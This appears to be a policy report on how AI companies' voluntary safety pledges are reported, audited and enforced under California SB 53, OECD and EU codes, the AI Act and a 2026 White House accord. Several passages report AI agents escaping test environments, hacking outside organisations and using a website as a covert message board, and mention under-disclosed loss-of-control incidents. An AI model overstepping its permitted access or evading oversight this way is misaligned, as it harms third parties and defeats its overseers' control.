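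Anthropic explained its changes in public, as the Seoul text requires, while xAI and Google DeepMind apparently did not explain theirs. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic's change is compatible with the fourth commitment, in which companies promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't keep below their thresholds. Anthropic could argue that it has only changed its approach, which the text allows. But the commitment makes no exception for what competitors do, so dropping a unilateral pause looks more like withdrawing part of the promise.

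Frequent revisions also make checking harder. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and 8 July 2026. Anyone checking a model's release has to work out which version applied on the release date. Anthropic helps by posting marked-up copies of most revisions.

### When a framework becomes a legal duty

In January 2026, California made part of the Seoul pledge mandatory for some signers. The law, SB 53, requires companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Fortune (2026). Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes SB 53 as the first law in the United States to regulate developers of frontier models.

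Companies must also follow their frameworks and not mislead the public about whether they do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, although the SaferAI researchers note that it is legally unclear what counts as one. New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI also call for frameworks.

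SB 53 still lets companies choose most of what they promise. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, described the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A company can change its plan as needed, so the law doesn't prevent it from weakening the plan, as xAI and Google DeepMind did in 2025.

A company can also put its legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. Anthropic has a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, which it uses to help comply with these laws. The SaferAI researchers considered the voluntary policy more comprehensive. If the legal duty applies only to the compliance framework, Anthropic can rewrite the voluntary policy without legal consequences.

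The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI treated the model as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project argued that the rating should have triggered additional safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

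OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company believed the model lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and its internal experts' judgement. But it admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

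OpenAI clarified the framework in the safety report that accompanied the model, but its position would be stronger if it had done so before the release. It also treated uncertainty inconsistently, assuming the worst about the model's hacking abilities but not about its autonomy. That doesn't prove a violation, since the missing safeguards may not have been required. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

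OpenAI had lobbied against California's SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen the law. A month earlier, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One expert told Fortune that stricter rules might also help OpenAI by creating an obstacle for competitors.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over that attack, accusing it of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The state wants a court to order changes and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation of the competition law. It argues in part that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). A company that makes safety promises in California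 can therefore face legal action under general business law too.

OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The state had served the company with an investigative subpoena in September. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of AI agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. If that is right, a researcher relying on OpenAI's published documents would have missed about two-thirds of the incidents.

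## Pledges with reporting duties: the G7 questionnaire and the European codes

The Seoul commitments required each signer to publish one document by a set date. Three other schemes call for regular reports, and they differ mainly in what happens after a company files one. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes companies' answers about the G7 code of conduct without checking them. Independent researchers review the reports that platforms file under the European Union's disinformation code, and since July 2025 auditors have also had to examine the same commitments. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI answer to a regulator that can demand documents and impose fines.

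### The G7 questionnaire

The G7 governments published their code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, after talks known as the Hiroshima AI Process. It lists 11 actions on matters such as assessing risks and reporting incidents, but at first nobody collected information on whether companies took them. In 2024 the G7 called on the OECD to develop ways of monitoring this, as the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) explains. The OECD ran a pilot, then launched a questionnaire on 7 February 2025.

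The form has questions on seven subjects, which CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists:

- how the organisation identifies risks
- information security
- transparency
- governance
- content authentication, which includes provenance data
- AI safety research
- work that advances human and global interests

The OECD posts each set of answers on a public website under the organisation's name.

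Thirteen companies promised to take part in the first round, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and seven Japanese companies, including NTT and SoftBank. In April 2025 the OECD published reports from 19 organisations (OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*).

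The OECD's later figures for this round don't match. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analysed submissions from 20 organisations, but the OECD's web page on the scheme, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, gives the number of reports in the same analysis as 25. Some organisations may have filed more than one report, or the page may count reports submitted late.

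Researchers can't calculate a response rate from these numbers, because the G7 code is meant for any organisation that develops advanced AI and has no fixed list of signers. A company that ignores the questionnaire breaks no promise unless it was one of the 13.

The organisations that did answer also vary widely, and include telecommunications companies, advisers, research bodies and educational institutions as well as the developers of the most advanced models. A statement about what "most respondents" do is therefore weak evidence of what those developers do.

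### What a common form can and cannot fix

EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* reprints the OECD's upbeat announcement of its analysis. The OECD said that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, and that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, such as adversarial testing.

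This is too strong, because the analysis used self-reports, which show only that organisations say they take such steps. The OECD warns on the reporting website that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before it publishes them. CADE notes that the OECD also says listing an organisation is not an endorsement or certification.

A shared form still shows when a company skips a commitment, because the answer is left blank. The election accord was weaker because its signers could leave a commitment out of their reports without saying so. If companies update their answers on the form every year, readers can also see when one of them stops claiming to do something.

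Answers to open-ended questions are still hard to compare. Two companies might both answer that outside experts test their models, even if one hired 50 specialists for two months and the other hired two consultants for an afternoon. A form that required the number of testers and days would show the difference, provided the numbers were true.

Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's research site, summarises proposals for later rounds that would address some of these problems. They include more structured guidance, tighter instructions for open-ended questions, tools for filtering reports by sector or size, and more transparent auditing and reporting practices, so that readers can tell what a company has done from what it intends to do. The last proposal matters most, because the others would make claims easier to compare but no more reliable.

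The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in June 2026 and invited organisations to update their reports annually. To be included in its next planned analysis, they had to use the revised form by 1 September (OECD). Organisations that miss that date are left out of the analysis but face no other penalty.

The incentives to take part are modest. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes internal benefits that participants said they gained from reporting. That is plausible, since filling in a long form can make a company find out what its own teams do, but this feedback came only from organisations that chose to report. Outside pressure is probably weak too, because only about half of AI stakeholders knew of the framework, and not in depth, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary.

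### The disinformation code and its AI promises

The EU's disinformation code is older and much more detailed. Companies first signed it in 2018, and a stronger version with 44 commitments followed in 2022. Its signers include online platforms, advertising groups, fact-checkers and researchers. Large platforms publish reports twice a year, with both written answers and figures, on a public website called the Transparency Centre.

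Most of the code is not about AI. Commitment 15 of the 2022 text is the main exception, and it applies to signers that develop or operate AI systems and spread AI-made or manipulated content through their services. They promise to "take into consideration" the AI Act's transparency duties and its list of banned manipulative practices. (The AI Act is the EU's main law on AI, which was still a proposal in 2022.) The commitment has two measures:

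- The company will "establish or confirm" policies against banned manipulation by AI systems that generate or alter content, for instance by warning users and detecting such content.
- It will do the same for policies that keep its own moderation algorithms trustworthy and respectful of users' rights.

These are weak promises. A company can meet the first by confirming a policy it already had, so a good report may not reflect any change from the baseline. The reporting requirement is also weak, because the company has to describe its policies but not disclose what share of AI-made videos it labels, which is the figure that would help most. Indicator had to estimate that share with its upload tests.

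Platforms do cover AI elsewhere in their reports. The reports published in 2026 have sections on protecting elections and on crises such as the war in Ukraine, according to Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports*. A platform that removes an AI-made video of a candidate may describe the removal in the elections section. However, readers can't tell from a total for all election disinformation how much of it concerned AI, and TikTok's figures under the election accord have the same weakness.

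### Independent reviews of the platforms' reports

Outsiders can review the reports that companies regularly publish. The most thorough review of whether companies kept their pledges came from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers. EDMO's *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) covers seven services from January to June 2024: Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, Bing, LinkedIn and TikTok. It examines eight core commitments, on subjects such as media literacy, fact-checking and researchers' access to data.

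EDMO found a "clear gap" between the platforms' promises and the verifiable evidence that they had kept them (Euronews, 2025). It also found consistent gaps in transparency, independent oversight and measurable outcomes. In its own summary, EDMO added that most of the services reacted to problems instead of preventing them, and that even formal agreements with outside groups often fell short in practice.

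A gap in verifiable evidence doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, just as a 0 in Wang and colleagues' scoring doesn't. EDMO's remark about formal agreements is more useful. A company can truthfully report that it has signed an agreement with fact-checkers, but only the fact-checkers know whether the agreement led to anything.

EDMO could make that kind of criticism because its reviewers did more than read the reports. Their findings on effectiveness reflect how researchers, fact-checkers and civil society organisations perceived the platforms' work, a limit EDMO acknowledges. These groups have first-hand knowledge, but many also want more data, money or cooperation from the platforms, which gives them a reason to be dissatisfied. Their views are better evidence about whether a partnership works than about whether the platforms reduced disinformation.

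EDMO published its review about a year after the period it covered, when the platforms had already filed reports on the second half of 2024. Sixto-García, Cabrera García-Ochoa and colleagues assessed seven of those later reports for IBERIFIER, a research project on disinformation in Spain and Portugal. The French group DE FACTO reviewed the major platforms' conduct from September 2024 to June 2025. These reviews amount to far more outside attention than the White House commitments have received, probably largely because the platforms report twice a year.

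### Signing the code and dropping parts of it

Twitter, now X, left the code in May 2023. Other companies have stayed but withdrawn from particular commitments. In January 2025, for example, Google told the European Commission, the EU's executive body, that it would not add fact-checks to its search results or YouTube and would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments.

Fact-checkers objected strongly to such partial withdrawals. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) analysed the reports on the second half of 2024 and argued in *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) that some platforms which had ignored their commitments for years were now officially abandoning them while "still presenting themselves as Code signatories". The network has an interest here, since platforms pay some fact-checkers, but anyone can check whether a company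 dropped commitments by comparing its earlier and later lists.

Partial withdrawal can also improve a company's record without any change in its conduct. Suppose a platform signs up to 40 measures and carries out 30, a rate of 75%. If it then withdraws from the other ten, its next report covers only the 30 it still carries out, and its rate rises to 100%. Anyone who tracks follow-through under this code therefore has to keep the original number of promises as the denominator, or at least publish the withdrawals next to the score.

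### How the yearly audits work

In February 2025, at the signers' request, the European Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed the code under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The endorsement took effect on 1 July 2025. The Commission calls the code a "significant and meaningful benchmark" for judging whether very large platforms comply with the DSA. Regulators called on the signers to implement "structural indicators", a set of common measures of disinformation, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

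The new status brought the code into the DSA's system of yearly audits. The system applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Article 37 of the law sets out how it works:

1. The company hires an auditor, usually a large accounting or consulting firm, and pays for the audit. Rules on independence limit the other business that the two can do with each other.
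2. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, and answer its questions.
3. The auditor examines the company's legal duties under the DSA and any commitments it has made under an endorsed code.
4. The auditor gives an opinion, which can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".
5. If the opinion is anything but positive, the company has a month to set out how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not doing so.
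6. The company publishes the audit within three months of receiving it, though it may remove confidential information from the public version.

An auditor can answer questions that EDMO couldn't. If a platform reports how many deceptive videos it removed, the auditor can inspect the records behind the figure. If it reports that a filter screens uploads for AI-made content, the auditor can ask engineers to show that the filter runs.

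However, the auditor has to judge the company against what it promised. For the AI commitment, that means checking whether the company has established or confirmed the relevant policies. A platform could deserve a positive opinion while leaving most AI-made posts unlabelled. The audit also covers only commitments the company has undertaken, so auditors don't assess fact-checking promises that a platform dropped before July 2025.

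A negative opinion on a voluntary commitment doesn't automatically lead to a fine. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the DSA itself, and it can use the company's record under the code as evidence of whether it did. A company that follows the code can still be found in breach of the DSA.

There is very little audit history so far. When the platforms published their first DSA audits in late 2024, the code didn't yet have its new status, so those audits couldn't show whether anyone had followed it. No audit could cover a full year under the endorsed code before July 2026. The first full set of platform reports linked to the DSA covers July to December 2025, but these are the companies' own accounts.

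### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The third scheme is closest to the Seoul commitments. Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

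The safety chapter turns several familiar promises into duties to report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A signer sends the office its safety framework and, before it puts a new model on the market, a report on the model's risks and safeguards. It also reports serious incidents by fixed deadlines. The first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, for example, is due within five days of the company learning that its model was involved.

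Much of this information never reaches the public. Signers promise to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks. Outsiders generally cannot tell whether a company filed its reports on time unless the company or the AI Office discloses it. The code is therefore easier for a regulator to check than the Seoul commitments, but not necessarily for anyone else.

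#### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported in August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026 the official list had 21 names, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The largest companies that Kroet named, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, were still on it. It also included Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and many smaller European companies.

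xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It has to show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign anything, arguing in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. No Chinese developer is on the list.

Of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments, eight signed the whole European code and xAI signed part of it. The other 11, including Meta, Nvidia, Samsung and Zhipu, did not sign. Some of them may do too little business with general-purpose models in Europe to need the code, so not signing doesn't show that they were avoiding scrutiny.

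#### What a signature is worth

Every company that provides such models in the EU has to obey the AI Act, whether or not it signs the code. Signing gives it a recognised way to show compliance. The European Commission has said it will focus its enforcement for signers on whether they follow the code, which makes supervision more predictable and reduces paperwork. A company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance by its own method, and the Commission warned in 2025 that non-signers might receive more requests for information.

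The code is unusual among joint pledges because signers benefit from signing only as long as the AI Office believes they are following it. This gives them a reason to keep records.

Adhering to the code does not guarantee that a company complies with the law, and the signer's own account does not prove that it does. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, two days before enforcement began, OpenAI outlined how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code. This was still a self-report, but this time a regulator could test it.

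### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Further rules that took effect on 10 August cover how companies must give the Commission technical access to a model, how the Commission picks independent experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

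The AI Office has few resources for the job. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics, according to the European Commission.

On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission wanted to know how developers of the most advanced models prevented people or AI from stealing the models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored the models' use after release. The Commission separately questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said these companies had not published the required summary of their training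 data or had not answered informal questions.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said the safety requests had not gone to every provider because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. Not receiving a request is therefore not a sign of good or bad conduct.

These questions cover subjects that document scoring handles badly, such as the protection of model weights. The AI Office can obtain in confidence information that companies prefer not to publish. Because it can also fine a company for incorrect or misleading answers, these answers carry more weight than any given to the G7 questionnaire.

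The requests may also have been demanding. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, wrote that the "Simple request for information" was not as simple as its title suggested (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). He described the supervision before August as very cooperative, and said the office now expected companies to have prepared.

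#### The escaped agents

The first serious test concerns AI agents that broke out of test environments. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's case was the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic's involved a model that had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), which recounts the Euronews report, says both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission has not publicly named the two companies.

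If the report is right, this is the clearest example so far of what a regulator adds to a joint pledge. The Brennan Center also received answers it considered incomplete, but could only give them a low grade.

Incident reporting has gone less well. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but it filed no formal report about an earlier incident, in May 2026, in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the lack of a report to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Independent security researchers revealed the incident that September and said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the attempted exploit. It had also filed no report about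 a German-language website that its agents had used as an improvised message board.

It isn't clear that OpenAI broke the rules. The AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but it is debatable how serious an incident has to be. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly, since the Hugging Face attack appears to be the worst of its known incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this attack was reportable but that future ones may not be.

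A duty to report serious incidents lets the company decide first whether an incident is serious. The company knows the most about what happened and has the most to lose from reporting it. A stricter rule would require a report whenever an AI agent reaches a real outside system without permission. Whether that happened is a yes-or-no question. The regulator would receive more trivial reports, but it would no longer depend on security researchers to discover incidents that a company had considered trivial.

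#### Does the law cover tests at all?

Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act applies to models that a company is still testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission's view that the duties on advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation, which depends on ideas such as "placing on the market". A test model that escapes may never have been on the market.

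Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, proposed using the code to get round part of this problem. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, promising to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. The AI Office could check whether they had done so.

This is a sensible place to start, because the code describes what a company should do in more detail than the Act does. But the Commission's power to fine companies comes from the Act. If a court decided that the Act doesn't cover models in testing, breaking a promise in the code might bring a company bad publicity and closer supervision but no fine.

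By early December 2026, the AI Office did not appear to have announced any fine or any finding that a signer had broken the code. This is weak evidence about compliance, because the office had held its enforcement powers for only four months.

### Did stricter reporting drive companies away?

Some evidence suggests that reporting duties discouraged companies from making commitments. Meta did not sign the European AI code, and xAI accepted only one chapter. Google withdrew from the disinformation code's fact-checking commitments shortly before they would have become subject to audit. The timing makes it plausible that the audits influenced Google's decision, although the company had also objected that fact-checks were unsuitable for its services.

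The sign-up totals don't show that tougher schemes consistently attract fewer companies. The G7 questionnaire, which has no checks or penalties, drew between 19 and 25 organisations in its first round. The AI code, which is backed by a regulator, has 21 full signers. Another EU code, on labelling AI-made content, had about 190 signers by the end of July 2026, days before the legal duties it supports took effect (CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*). These totals aren't directly comparable, because far more organisations use AI to make content than build advanced models.

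Whether companies sign seems to depend more on what they gain by staying out than on how strict the code is. A developer that refuses to sign the AI code still has to obey the AI Act, and it loses an easier way of showing that it does, so signing is often the less burdensome choice. A platform that drops a fact-checking commitment, by contrast, no longer has to do something that the DSA doesn't directly require, and no auditor will check whether it does. If this is right, companies are more likely to sign a code when it is backed by legal duties, and less likely to accept purely voluntary commitments when those are audited. Three schemes are too few to prove this, but it fits what most of the large companies did.

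Companies also have a reasonable complaint about duplication. A large platform already has to publish regular transparency reports under the DSA and assess its risks every year, including risks to elections. If it describes its policy on AI fakes there, it gains little by describing the policy again for the disinformation code. Developers of advanced models may have to explain their safety testing to the OECD, the AI Office and California, each in a different format. The OECD states that taking part in its framework does not amount to compliance with any other, so completing its form doesn't replace completing the others. Observatorio Global UDLAP lists a proposal to reduce this overlap by clarifying where the G7 framework fits among the others.

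Meta made nearly the opposite objection to the AI code, that it went beyond the law. Both complaints can be fair about different parts of a code, but a company can't make both about the same requirement.

Regulators could remove much of the repetition by accepting one another's forms, but cutting too many separate accounts would make inconsistencies harder to find. Microsoft's conflicting figures for its election training sessions came to light because it had reported them twice. California's claim that OpenAI kept most of its incidents from the public also depends on comparing what the company told investigators with what it disclosed publicly.

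## The White House accord of September 2026

European regulators can fine a company that breaks the AI Act, but no regulator enforces the newest American pledge. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that the accord calls AI "super intelligence" because the president prefers that name. Some reports list SpaceX as a signer instead of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

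All six companies had already made the Seoul commitments, and all but xAI had made the 2023 White House commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made both, did not sign the 2026 accord.

In early December, the accord was about ten weeks old, and the companies had published little about carrying it out. Outsiders can therefore still record what each signer was doing before the accord. Wang and colleagues did not record this kind of baseline when they scored the 2023 commitments.

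### The four layers

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which fits on one page. It describes four layers of "controls and audits" for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also ensures that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
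2. **An internal team.** The company empowers a team to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** The company partners with an independent outside body, which assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the people who run the controls, receives reports from them and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure that problems get fixed.

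The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices.

Large companies check their accounts in much the same way. Internal auditors review the finance department's work, an outside accounting firm reviews it again, and both report to an audit committee of the board. But financial auditors work to detailed public standards and publish an opinion, while the accord has no standards for the auditor to apply and doesn't ask for a public opinion.

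The phrase "as intended" also limits audits, because an auditor who follows the text closely would check whether a company's controls work as designed, but not whether they are strong enough. If a company builds a filter to catch half of all requests for help with chemical weapons, and it does catch half, an auditor could approve it even though the other half get through.

The promise about hacking is easier to check because it concerns a result. If a signer's model breaks into another organisation's systems, the signer's controls have failed, however good they seemed. The victim or a security researcher may also discover the break-in without the company's help, as happened with OpenAI and RubyGems.

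The promise about the internal team is much vaguer because it depends on the word "empower", which had already proved hard to score in the 2023 commitments. The accord also doesn't require the team to be separate from the staff who run the controls, so a company could ask people to check their own work.

### How binding is "should"?

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that under the accord, companies "should" put the four layers in place. Writers of technical standards usually use "should" for a recommendation and "shall" for a requirement. On that reading, a signer without an auditor has not followed a recommendation, but it hasn't broken a promise.

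The end of the text makes this reading hard to defend. The signers write that the controls and audits are critical whether or not the law requires them, and that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The most natural interpretation is that the accord recommends the four layers to every frontier developer and that the six signers promise to adopt them. A signer could still dispute how and when to adopt the layers, but it couldn't reasonably claim that it never promised an audit.

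News reports made the wording sound stronger than it is. Webindia123 reported that the document "mandates" the layers, and the Associated Press wrote that the companies "would" implement controls.

### What the text leaves out

The accord lacks five things that would make it easier to check:

- **A deadline.** The text has no date for any of the layers.
- **A definition of independence.** It doesn't limit what other business an auditor can do with the company, or specify which directors count as independent.
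- **Publication.** The signers expect the four layers to give the public confidence in the technology, but nobody has to publish an audit, a summary or even the auditor's name.
- **A penalty.** The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the accord has no stated consequences for a company that ignores it.
- **An enforcer.** No person or agency has the job of checking compliance.

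Trump told reporters that he would name someone in the coming days to oversee the agreement, and that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes this committee as a board to oversee AI safety. No findings from an overseer or a committee appear to be public.

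Each company also chooses its own auditor. The auditor therefore has a reason to be lenient, since it could lose the next contract if its report is harsh. The same is true under the EU's Digital Services Act, but the accord has none of that law's rules on independence, access and publication, so the choice of auditor matters much more.

Breaking the accord could still carry some legal risk. California is already suing OpenAI, partly on the grounds that its safety promises were deceptive. A signer that falsely announced it had an independent auditor might face a similar claim. This argument works best against false statements, though, so it would be weaker against a company that said nothing about its auditor.

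### Support and criticism

Basu summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump defended the accord as an alternative to regulation. According to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, he said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" from companies that understood they had to do it, and called the agreement "almost like a constitution". Earlier that day he had promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology.

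Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, was more cautious, saying that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord was meant to balance regulation against the freedom that innovation needs. He pointed out that innovation includes better methods for making models safe, which a rigid rule could also slow down. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but added that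 it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Critics doubted that companies would police themselves. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, cited the recent hacking incidents and warned that the consequences would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argued instead that self-regulation could work if backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight.

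This disagreement is partly about what to compare the accord with. It is clearly weaker than a law requiring the same audits. But the president had just ruled out restrictions on the technology, so the realistic alternative at the federal level may have been no audits. Compared with that, the accord is an improvement if the audits happen, though the critics are right that nothing in the text makes them happen.

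The signers acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. The News International reports that state rules and draft federal rules already include internal controls and outside auditors. If lawmakers codify the steps, evidence from the accord's first year could show which parts need tighter wording.

### What the signers already had

Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form, or had promised to. The table lists what was public before 29 September 2026. "None found" means there is no clear public evidence, though the company may still have had something suitable.

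| Signer | Internal controls | Internal team | External auditor or evaluator | Board committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safety framework | Responsible Scaling Officer | Promise of outside review for some risk reports | None found |
| Google | Safety framework | AGI Safety Council | Outside testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro | None found |
| Meta | Safety framework | None found | None found | None found |
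| Nvidia | Safety framework | None found | A public red-teaming event in 2023 | None found |
| OpenAI | Safety framework | Safety Advisory Group | Outside testers for GPT-4o; METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack | Safety and Security Committee |
| xAI | Safety framework | None found | Dropped a promise to let outsiders test its safeguards | None found |

All six companies had published a safety framework before the accord, so a signer that cites its framework as proof of internal controls is citing something it already had. A framework is also only a policy, so having one doesn't prove that the controls work. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. All three had frameworks at the time.

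The day before the signing, OpenAI had also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The halt is better evidence of working controls than a policy document, but it can't be attributed to the accord.

The entries for internal teams come mostly from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), and none quite matches the team the accord describes. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes sure that the company designs its safety policy well and carries it out. That job includes checking, but an officer who is responsible for a policy is not an independent judge of it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on models' capabilities and safeguards, then recommends to the company's leaders which safeguards a model needs, whereas the accord's team would have to find out whether those safeguards work.

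Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council is probably the closest match, because its job includes periodically reviewing how the company implements its framework. But in 2025 the company made the framework less specific about its oversight bodies, so outsiders can't easily tell who is responsible for what.

Most of the outside work in the table examined models, while the accord calls for someone to examine controls. Apollo Research, for example, was one of the outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such a test can reveal that a model has a dangerous ability, but not whether Google would notice someone using that ability after release. METR's August 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents came closer to examining controls because it looked into an actual failure, but it covered only one incident.

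This difference will matter when companies report on the accord, because they may list tests they already commission as the work of an "auditor or evaluator". OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026) already described the company's earlier White House commitments and developers' work with a federal AI standards centre as building blocks for regulation. A test by that centre would be useful, but it would satisfy the accord only if it assessed the company's controls.

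OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, more than two years before the accord, and made it an independent committee of the board in September 2024. Other signers could meet the accord's board-committee pledge with little effort, since it asks them only to "designate" a committee. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are publicly traded and must already have independent audit committees. Adding AI safety to an existing committee's duties would satisfy the text, although it might not give directors the time or expertise to do the work.

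### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has produced the most informative outside assessment since the signing. It reviewed Anthropic twice in November 2026, and in one review it used the company's internal data to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

METR also reviewed the risk report that Anthropic had published in August and concluded that it understated the acceleration. METR could tell because it had seen evidence that the public had not.

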